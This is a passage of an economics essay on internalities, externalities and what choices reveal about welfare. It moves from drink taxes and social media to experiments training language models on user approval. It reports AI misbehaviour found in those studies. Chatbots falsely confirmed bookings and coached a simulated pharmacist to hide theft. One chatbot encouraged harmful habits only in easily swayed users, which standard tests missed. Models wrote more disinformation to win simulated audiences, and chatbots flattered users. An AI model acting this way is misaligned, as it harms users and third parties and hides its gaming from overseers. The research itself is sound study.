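Someone who agrees with Mill that the government should not tax people for their own good would leave out the internality. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the best tax would then be about 0.4 cents, slightly more than the rounded figures in the table would give. In 2019, the most common rate among American cities that taxed sugary drinks was 1 cent. As a national rate, this would be too low if internalities count and more than twice the right amount if they do not. In the researchers' model, a government that ignored people's mistakes when setting the tax would lose nearly $1 billion a year in benefits.

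The internality estimate rests on the assumption that people who give the same answers about their tastes and health have the same tastes, so that any remaining link between knowledge or self-control and purchases is due to error. This assumption could easily be wrong. People who love sweet drinks may avoid learning about nutrition, and people who drink a lot of them may report poor self-control because they know how much they drink. In both cases, the method would count a taste as an error and set the tax too high. Allcott and colleagues call this the main weakness of their approach. Researchers could solve part of the problem by giving nutrition lessons to randomly chosen people, but they couldn't give people perfect self-control in the same way.

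### Gym contracts

DellaVigna and Malmendier compared what gym members on monthly contracts paid with what the same visits would have cost on ten-visit passes. On average, these members would have saved $600 over their time at the club by using the passes. Measuring their loss this way requires no view about how much exercise is good for them.

People on monthly gym contracts were 17% more likely to stay enrolled beyond a year than people who had committed to a full year. Monthly members could leave at any time, but many who were paying too much apparently kept putting off cancelling. A sophisticated member might choose a flat fee because each visit then costs nothing extra and is harder to skip, but this does not explain the difference in enrollment.

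The money that members lost went to the clubs, whereas nobody gains the years that a smoker loses. The $600 is therefore partly a transfer from customers to owners, and someone who cares only about the total across both groups might not mind it. It also means the clubs would have lost revenue by telling members about the cheaper option. A company that optimised its contracts for revenue could arrive at the same design without knowing anything about its customers' psychology.

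### Time on social media

The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use comes from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Allcott and colleagues recruited them through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers counted Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as social media, so some of the recorded time was ordinary browsing.

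To measure habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Any change took effect the next day, and most users could not override a limit immediately. The tool was optional, but they report that 89% used it and 78% still had limits that restricted them in the final weeks. App use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which would make little sense if they expected to stop when they meant to.

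Most participants seem to have predicted their own use fairly well. People without the limits underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, although they did so repeatedly, even after being reminded of their recent use. Participants were worse at acting on what they knew about habits. The paid group correctly predicted that the payments would have lasting effects, but when told three weeks ahead that the payments were coming, they barely cut down early to make the later reduction easier. Their early response was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully take habit into account.

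The 31% figure depends heavily on this model. The limits reduced daily use by 22 minutes, and the researchers assumed that this was all the use that poor self-control caused directly. Because use today raises use tomorrow, they calculated that permanently eliminating poor self-control would reduce use by 48 minutes a day. More than half of that estimate comes from projecting the effects of habit, using assumptions about how quickly habit fades. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger figure.

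Individual effects also varied widely around the average, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The limits and the payments had larger effects on people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut down. Both were better targeted than the drink labels, probably because the limits let people choose how much help they wanted.

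Poor self-control cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Other studies estimate that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its American users. So people can use a product more than they want to and still be much better off with it than without it.

The effects on well-being were also modest. The payments raised an overall measure by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and did not significantly change happiness, anxiety or depression. Experiments that had people deactivate Facebook or Instagram found similar effects. Four weeks without Facebook raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and a 2025 study found a gain of about 0.05 from a further five weeks without Facebook or Instagram.

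Participants in the main experiment were adult volunteers in the first year of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them towards limits that matched the amount of use they called ideal. A limit feature that people had to find in a settings menu would probably have a much smaller effect. The experiment also took place before short videos became so common, and those videos may have made the apps harder to stop using.

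### Apps that people wish did not exist

Allcott and colleagues treated each user separately, but one person's use can affect people who don't use the platform. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this effect among American college students. They asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to stop using the app for four weeks. A computer drew the actual offer independently of their answers, and students who had asked for more than the offer got nothing, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

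Each student considered three situations. In the first, nobody else at their university left the app. In the second, the researchers had asked all the other participating students to leave. In the third, the student decided whether all participants, including themselves, should leave together.

| Average payment needed | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| To leave after others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
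| For everyone to leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would pay for everyone to leave. By their own valuations, about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off if the app had not existed.

To see how this is possible, let u(1, X) be what a student gets from using an app when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) what the student gets from staying off it. The usual measure of a product's benefit takes other people's use as given:

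u(1, X) − u(0, X) = 55

The effect of the product's existence compares using it with a world where nobody does:

u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = −24

If we set u(0, 0), the value of a world without the app, to zero, the average TikTok user is $24 worse off because the app exists (u(1, X) = −24), but would be $79 worse off as one of the few people without it (u(0, X) = −79). Staying on the app is the right choice for each student, even though together their choices make most of them worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

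The trap can occur among fully rational people with perfect self-control, so the harm is an externality. A usage limit would not free them, because each person would be worse off quitting alone than staying. When the researchers asked students why they used an app they would rather see disappear, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Some mentioned addiction, but a wish for help with quitting cannot explain the main result, because students could have been paid to quit alone and on average demanded $55 to do so.

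People who do not use an app can also suffer from it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that students who used TikTok would pay an average of $24 for everyone to leave it. The average across all students, including the minority who did not use TikTok, was $43.

To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies, or disliked seeing other people on their phones, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps. These users placed a large positive value on the apps in all versions of the question, including the one in which everyone would lose them. The wording and a general hostility to technology are therefore unlikely to explain the results for TikTok and Instagram.

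It is harder to say how common the trap is. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. In a hypothetical question, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who took part. The mass departure would have gone ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought the departure more likely were willing to pay more for it, so doubts that it would happen probably made the trap look smaller than it was.

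The trap gives companies a reason to make life worse for people who do not use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that iPhone users see when they text someone who has another kind of phone. If the bubbles embarrass teenagers into buying iPhones, sales rise although the phone is no better. A system that learned from usage alone would treat such a feature as an improvement, because it increases usage. Asking customers whether they are glad they bought the phone would not reveal the problem either, since they may well be glad to have escaped the bubbles.

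### Feeds that learn from quick reactions

Platforms that rank posts by engagement use people's reactions directly to decide what to show them. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of reaction, including whether the user would reply to the tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. Randomised experiments at the company had shown that people spent more time on the site with this kind of ranking than with tweets in chronological order.

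*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) examined whether people liked the tweets that Twitter's algorithm showed them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one without knowing which feed it came from.

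Among political tweets, the algorithm's choices were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They also worsened readers' feelings about those opponents by 0.17 standard deviations. Across all tweets, expressions of anger rose by 0.47 standard deviations, about twice as much as sadness or anxiety. Readers themselves felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the algorithm's selection. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since companies want people to come back.

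Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them. Evidently, people can reply to an infuriating tweet without wanting more like it. This suggests that the same ranking can harm users, by showing them political posts they say they do not want, and also harm other people, by giving more attention to posts that attack them.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the collected tweets that each participant had said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's selection. Much of the harm to outsiders seems to have come through the bias b in the theory of approval, so a better measure of what users wanted reduced it. The improvement was incomplete, because the third feed may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their existing views and fewer from the other side.

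This audit comes close to measuring amplification, but the chronological feed lacks more than training on engagement. It has no ranking at all and shows only accounts that the user follows, so some of the difference between the feeds may come from posts by strangers. The audit recorded people's feelings immediately after each tweet, not weeks later, and did not measure harm to the people under attack. Readers judged whether tweets were hostile and could have misread them, but the results were broadly similar when GPT-4, a language model, answered the same questions.

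Quick reactions can also carry prejudices that people would reject if they stopped to think. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) builds on evidence that snap decisions are usually more prejudiced than slow ones. An algorithm that learns from snap decisions may therefore learn the prejudice, even if no one intended it.

Researchers compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learns from how people respond as they scroll through friends' posts, and People You May Know learns from whom they choose as friends. Users reported acting more automatically when scrolling than when choosing friends, according to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute. In the United States, News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends. In India, it was less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. People You May Know had no detectable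 bias of this kind.

The two algorithms differ in many ways besides the speed of the choices they learn from, so the comparison alone cannot prove that haste causes the bias. Agan and colleagues therefore also ran a randomised laboratory experiment, in which more automatic behaviour produced more biased algorithms, according to an announcement for Princeton's *CITP Seminar*. Together, the experiment and the audit make a good case that learning from hasty choices was at least part of the problem on Facebook.

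When the algorithm hides a Black friend's posts, a white user may miss news he would have been glad to read, which is an internality. The friend loses an audience through no fault of their own, which is an externality. An algorithm that learned from slower choices could reduce both losses. But if the user would still prefer to avoid Black friends' posts after careful thought, he loses nothing by his own standards when the algorithm hides them. The friend still loses the audience, and giving the user more time to think would not help.

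### Which choices to trust

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, but to measure an internality, they must first assume that some choices are mistaken. Allcott and colleagues describe this tension in their work on sugary drinks. They resolve it as Bernheim and Rangel proposed, by deciding which choices to treat as evidence of what is good for people, a decision they cannot base on the data alone.

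In an experiment with grocery deliveries, people ordered food in advance and could change the order when it arrived. On average they switched to less healthy items, and about a third wanted to restrict their own ability to switch. People may have given in to temptation at the door, or they may have had a better idea by then of what they felt like eating. The wish for a restriction is good evidence of temptation, but only for those who expressed it. Even if switching was a mistake, the switch itself does not show how much it cost anyone in dollars.

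The other estimates depend on similar decisions.

| Subject | Trusted choices | Distrusted choices | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | What smokers want for their future selves | Smoking more than that today | Long-term plans may neglect present pleasure |
| Sugary drinks | Purchases by informed people who report good self-control | The extra amount that similar people buy | Some people may simply like the drinks more |
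| Phone apps | Limits set the day before | Use that the limits would have prevented | The surveys encouraged people to set limits |
| Political tweets | Answers to a survey | Replying, lingering and other reactions | People may give answers that sound respectable |

Bursztyn and colleagues asked students about different situations and believed their answers, so they did not have to distrust any of the students' choices. A critic of paternalism could therefore accept their evidence and still oppose taxing cigarettes for smokers' own good.

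Externalities also require judgement, but mostly about which losses should count. A student who feels left out because everyone else is on TikTok might feel equally left out if the others all took up tennis, and few people would want to tax tennis for that reason. The case for intervening is stronger when a company has deliberately made staying away unpleasant, or when most users would also like to leave.

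Developers who train a system on behaviour make the same kind of decision, often without noticing it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) points out that a recommender system predicts clicks, while its designers hope to learn preferences. Developers who train it on clicks alone treat every click as a considered choice, including those users would take back.

More data does not remove the need to decide whether to trust people's ratings over their choices. Anwar and colleagues tested their method for separating lasting value from temptation on simulated users and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, and it did better than recommenders that ignored temptation. But if ratings were no more thoughtful than choices, the same data would lead to a different conclusion about which films were good for people.

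Allcott and colleagues suggest evaluating a feature by asking whether users would want it if they were choosing in advance. People might plan to spend more time on an app that had become more entertaining, but ask for autoplay to be off. Session length would not reveal this difference. A chatbot company could apply the test by asking users in the afternoon whether they want the chatbot to hint at more to come when they say goodnight.

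## Experiments that train models on approval

The audits of social media compared feeds that differed in many ways. Researchers who train a language model can compare it with the same model before training, which comes much closer to measuring amplification. In most of these experiments, other language models play the users, because testing a worsening chatbot on real people would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. The experiments give good evidence that training on approval can harm users, and weaker evidence that it harms anyone else.

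### Raters who prefer agreement

The early evidence came from paid raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

The researchers tested whether raters had encouraged this by analysing 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid raters had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the raters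 also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at what happened when Anthropic used a preference model trained partly on these choices. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to what users thought of an argument, and it repeated more of their mistakes. Yet when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from an older model and kept the one that the preference model scored highest, the chosen answers repeated fewer of users' mistakes. This fits the theory, in which a preference model's effect depends on the replies the original model tends to give. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before the reinforcement learning began, so training on approval cannot explain all of its sycophancy.

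More recent work has tried to find where in training sycophancy arises. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 13 saved versions of models from five families. Versions trained only on a large body of text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. Later training usually starts with examples of good answers before it uses preferences, so the result does not single out approval as the cause. Shapira and colleagues isolated the preference model's role more directly. In their computational experiments, the difference between its scores for agreement and for correction predicted whether training would make a model more or less sycophantic.

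Some users are right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement before looking at what raters preferred. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who judged the replies | All claims | Wrong claims about morality or other people |
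|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters, as if they had written the requests | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website that compares chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. The last column is more worrying for third parties, because a moral or personal dispute usually has someone on the other side. In these cases, users of the public website strongly preferred replies that took their side. Sharma and colleagues expected feedback to be more reliable when someone other than the user who holds the mistaken belief judges the reply, and this result somewhat supports that view. But the three datasets contain different conversations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who was judging.

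### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward bad advice. Their models are old by now, but the experiment remains one of the most detailed of its kind. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and put it in four situations:

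- It counselled people with problems such as gambling, drinking or anger.
- It made bookings with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the failure.
- It advised people who were wondering whether to try something risky for the first time.
- It answered political questions from people with clear views.

Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, a method that makes replies from the first group more likely and replies from the second less likely. KTO does not need two answers to the same message. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

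Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking chatbot falsely told users that it had made their booking, or tried to talk them out of the trip. The counselling chatbot encouraged people to keep drinking or taking drugs if that was what they wanted to hear. When people were unsure about a risky choice, the chatbot left out the dangers, and more of the simulated users went ahead. The political chatbot, which had often agreed with users from the start, came to endorse even extreme views. Google's Gemma-2 models, which are up to three times larger, also became much more harmful.

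The model could change this quickly because each round of training started from the result of the one before. The original model rarely behaved badly, and the theory predicts that one round of light training will do little to a rare behaviour, but small changes can compound over many rounds. In an invented example, if 1% of replies are harmful and each round doubles the odds of a harmful reply, the share reaches about 24% after five rounds and 91% after ten.

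In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for counselling. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the counselling experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sensible advice. The chatbot could read notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly, because no other policy would have earned such high ratings from both groups.

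The chatbot also learned to use notes that did not mention gullibility. In one variation, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they continued. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

This pattern makes the harm hard to find. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change when 2% of users were gameable. A developer looking at average ratings would see only an improvement, although the people with the most serious internalities were getting the worst advice. Giving a model information about the user can also make its replies worse, even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement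 rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

Some of the counselling conversations also put other people at risk, because the problems included theft and violence. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to replace the stock exactly so that nobody would notice. She gave the rating without any input from her employer. The theory predicts this behaviour when advice the user wants to hear also harms outsiders. But the main results combine theft and violence with problems such as smoking and overspending, so they do not show whether harm to others grew as much as harm to the user.

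### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models for tasks where success depends on pleasing an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people with different life stories chose between each pair of messages. One training method taught the model to write messages like the winners. A second also taught it to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

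In their summary, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The increases in harm are relative to low starting rates, and the sales and election figures each pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another. The table below shows results from the second training method, with each gain matched to the harm from the same run. An untrained model competing with itself would win 50% of contests.

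| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. The increases were small in absolute terms. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Populist rhetoric, which El and Zou also count as a harm, rose two to three percentage points in the campaign statements, from about 25%.

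The results also depended on the audience. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and other demographic facts instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again increased. But on average, election disinformation did not increase, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

Some of this harm fell on the people who gave their approval, although El and Zou argue that the public usually bears it. In the sales task, the people who approved of the message were often the ones it misled. One pitch falsely said that a watch case was made of silicone. A customer who bought the watch for that reason would have approved of something that was worse for her than she thought, and that difference is the bias b in the theory. Similarly, when a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, the first people it misled were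 the readers who liked it.

Election disinformation is a clearer externality because the election result affects everyone, including people who never saw the campaign statement. In the runs shown above, disinformation rose by about 1.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence that training on approval harms third parties, particularly since the average increase disappeared with the second audience.

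Models can also learn to serve one side in a negotiation. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that ordinary training makes assistants too accommodating for this work, so they reveal their clients' private information and give way at the first resistance. The researchers trained a small model to negotiate prices, job offers, meeting times and the division of goods. When it acted for a buyer, it opened below its target price 78% of the time, up from 3% before training. Across six kinds of negotiation, it did about as well for its clients as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2.

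The client's score does not include what happens to the other side. When two people haggle over a price, each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. Some negotiations let both sides gain, for example when one person cares more about salary and the other about the starting date, and a better bargainer may find such deals. But the training rewards the model for finding them only if they also help the client. It rewarded good outcomes for the client instead of the client's approval, so the seller's loss did not come from mismeasuring what the client wanted.

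### What simulated people can show

Researchers decide how their simulated users behave, which limits what the experiments can show. Williams and colleagues instructed some simulated users to reward bad advice, so their results show how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many real people would give them. They admit that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for trying something risky to reliably lead to a good experience. They argue, however, that a small minority of gameable users is enough to produce the harm. This is a reasonable argument for taking the risk seriously, but developers cannot use it to estimate how much harm to expect.

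Real people may also punish false claims that a simulated audience would miss. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge, and that a language model playing a customer may prefer writing that resembles its own. They checked one result with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. So the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, though the check did not test how they would react to discovering a false claim.

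Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise sycophancy research in general for not examining how people perceive sycophancy. A user might see ordinary politeness in a reply that a grading model classes as flattery, or the reverse.

Simulated users are particularly poor substitutes for people with self-control problems. They do not lose sleep or develop a habit over several months, so these experiments are better suited to studying misleading or flattering replies than addiction. The simulations of audiences and chatbot users also leave out people who are harmed by conversations they take no part in, like the falsely accused neighbour.

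### Ratings given after the consequences

If users overrate a reply because they cannot foresee its effects, developers could wait until the effects are known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the effects instead. In their main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. It can see all the details, while the customer has to ask about them. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, gets a score of

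U = price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid

if she buys one that meets her needs. If the cheapest suitable television costs $800 and she pays $1,000, her score is 0.8. She scores −1 if she buys an unsuitable one and 0 if she buys nothing.

When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero. The chatbot began to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. In the alternative method, another model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the evaluator saw the simulation before rating. Satisfaction and the true score both rose with this method.

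A chatbot can raise a customer's first rating by exaggerating, since that rating depends on what she believes about the television. The method works because the simulated outcome depends on the television's real resolution, which the chatbot's words cannot change. Even if the simulation contains mistakes, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading her as long as those mistakes do not depend on what it told her.

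Liang and colleagues also compared the two versions in an online shopping exercise with 200 human participants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

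The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters when a product either meets a need or does not, but the effects of talking to a chatbot every night are much harder to simulate. Hindsight also does not settle what to do when the chatbot has changed what the person wants, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

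Collecting real ratings over a longer period would avoid a simulation, but it might reward slower forms of manipulation. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns. The training was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm, but they expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-term training improve. Anwar and colleagues instead correct for poor self-control directly, but their tests measured only what was good for the viewer.

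Liang and colleagues ran one test that bears on other people, giving a privacy benchmark to chatbots trained only on shopping. One measure of disclosing private information rose from 0.13 to 0.16 after training on immediate ratings and fell to 0.09 after training on hindsight ratings. Learning to be honest with customers may also have made the chatbot more careful with other people's information. But this was a side effect, and the simulated outcomes concerned only the customer.

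Feedback about consequences can protect outsiders when it includes what happens to them. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes AI agents doing each other favours that may harm the work of an absent team. Without any remedy, 43.9% of the favours designed as traps did harm. A penalty for harming the absent team cut this to 24.1%, but the agents also did fewer favours. When an automatic check instead identified which piece of code had caused an error, the figure fell to 20.7% and the agents did more favours than before. The agents received this feedback as they worked, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about training. The check also relied on a computer being able to detect broken code, whereas no automatic check would discover that a neighbour had lost his home.

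### Training signals that cover other people

Developers more often try to protect outsiders with harmlessness labels, which mark the less harmful of two replies. Sharma and colleagues explain that the preference model for Claude 2 combined human judgements of helpfulness with an AI system's judgements of harmlessness. Such labels can cover harm to the user as well as to others.

Williams and colleagues tested whether these labels would stop their chatbots from exploiting users. They added examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training, and in some runs these examples made up three-quarters of the data. This hardly reduced the harmful counselling, although it improved the chatbot's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. This is probably because the labels and the ratings applied to different conversations, so the chatbot could behave well in situations like those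 in the safety data while still telling gameable users what they wanted to hear.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version by following written principles. Filtering helped in some situations, but no version was clearly the best. In the counselling task, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped giving false confirmations and instead talked users out of booking, a harm the filter often missed. These tests mainly concerned harm to users, and the results do not show separately how well either remedy protected the victims of theft and violence.

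Written principles can explicitly distinguish the two harms. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), for example, quotes principles that put the well-being of third parties above users' wishes and treat a user's consent as relevant when a risk affects only that user. But the wording matters, because a principle that sounds kind can encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played down the same values. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

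A company can also refuse to let customers train its models for certain purposes. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the election task but had no similar restriction on sales or social media. A rule like this can protect outsiders without anyone having to measure the harm to them. But it blocks harmless uses too, and customers can avoid it by training an open model, as El and Zou did.

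Another approach is to collect preferences from a wider range of people. The raters from five countries showed almost no general preference for agreement and a slight preference against it when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters partly for this reason. They did not train models on the different datasets to see whether the choice of raters changed the models' behaviour. Even a representative sample of the public would rarely include the particular person a reply affects.

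To compare these remedies directly, researchers could train several versions of one model and test each on both kinds of harm. *TrustMI* (2026) has two suitable categories of request. One covers requests that affect a specific other person when the assistant has heard only the user's account, such as help with a complaint to a landlord about a neighbour. The other covers requests that put the user's own money, job or standing at risk, such as help with a letter resigning without notice. The landlord complaint would be the harder test, because the researchers would have to check that the model still helped people whose complaints were true.

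## Randomised experiments with chatbot users

Simulated users cannot repair a friendship or miss a chatbot, so researchers have also run randomised experiments on real people. Because people are assigned to chatbots at random, if one group becomes less willing to apologise to a friend, the chatbot is probably the reason. The researchers made chatbots warmer or more agreeable by giving them instructions or altering their internal workings, not by training them on approval. The results therefore show how such behaviour affects people, but not how much of it comes from training on approval.

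### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Participants did not know that the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

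The table shows the effect of getting the flattering reply instead of the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to an AI or a human (801) | Own quarrel (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
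| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. One likely reason is that the flattering replies included less about the other person's point of view. Neither the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) nor whether participants believed a human had written it affected their judgements.

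People therefore preferred the reply that made them less likely to make amends, and a small amount of training on such ratings would make flattery more common. If the user was at fault, the friend doesn't get an apology, which is an externality, and the user may lose the friendship, which is an internality. A single reply could cause both harms and still get a good rating.

Nobody running the experiments checked whether participants later apologised in person or whether any friendships suffered, and nobody asked the people they had quarrelled with. For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is at least some reason to think an apology was due. There was no such verdict on the real quarrels, where the effects were smallest, and some of the people who saw no need to apologise may have been right.

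The choice of comparison matters even more, because the experiments cannot separate the harm of flattery from the benefit of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no group that received no advice. They also had no neutral chatbot, because in practice people often took neutral replies as mild approval. Suppose someone would have rated herself 4 for being in the right if she had talked to nobody. A one-point difference in ratings between the two chatbots could mean that flattery raised her rating to 5, that criticism lowered it to 3, or something in between.

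### Flattering advice that changes minds

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who received no advice. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as investing savings, estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Random assignment then determined whether they decided straight away, talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

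The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported whatever the participant was leaning towards. To see whether this pushed people to extremes, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions:

effect = (gap between the two groups after a chat) − (gap without a chat)

Without a chat, the gap between the groups was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% expected the gap to grow. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have encouraged that answer, but few of them expected a result close to the actual one.

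The size of the effect depends partly on three tasks that each had only two options, where a small change of mind can reverse a choice. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty in those tasks instead of their choices, the reduction was about 0.14, which was still clearly different from zero.

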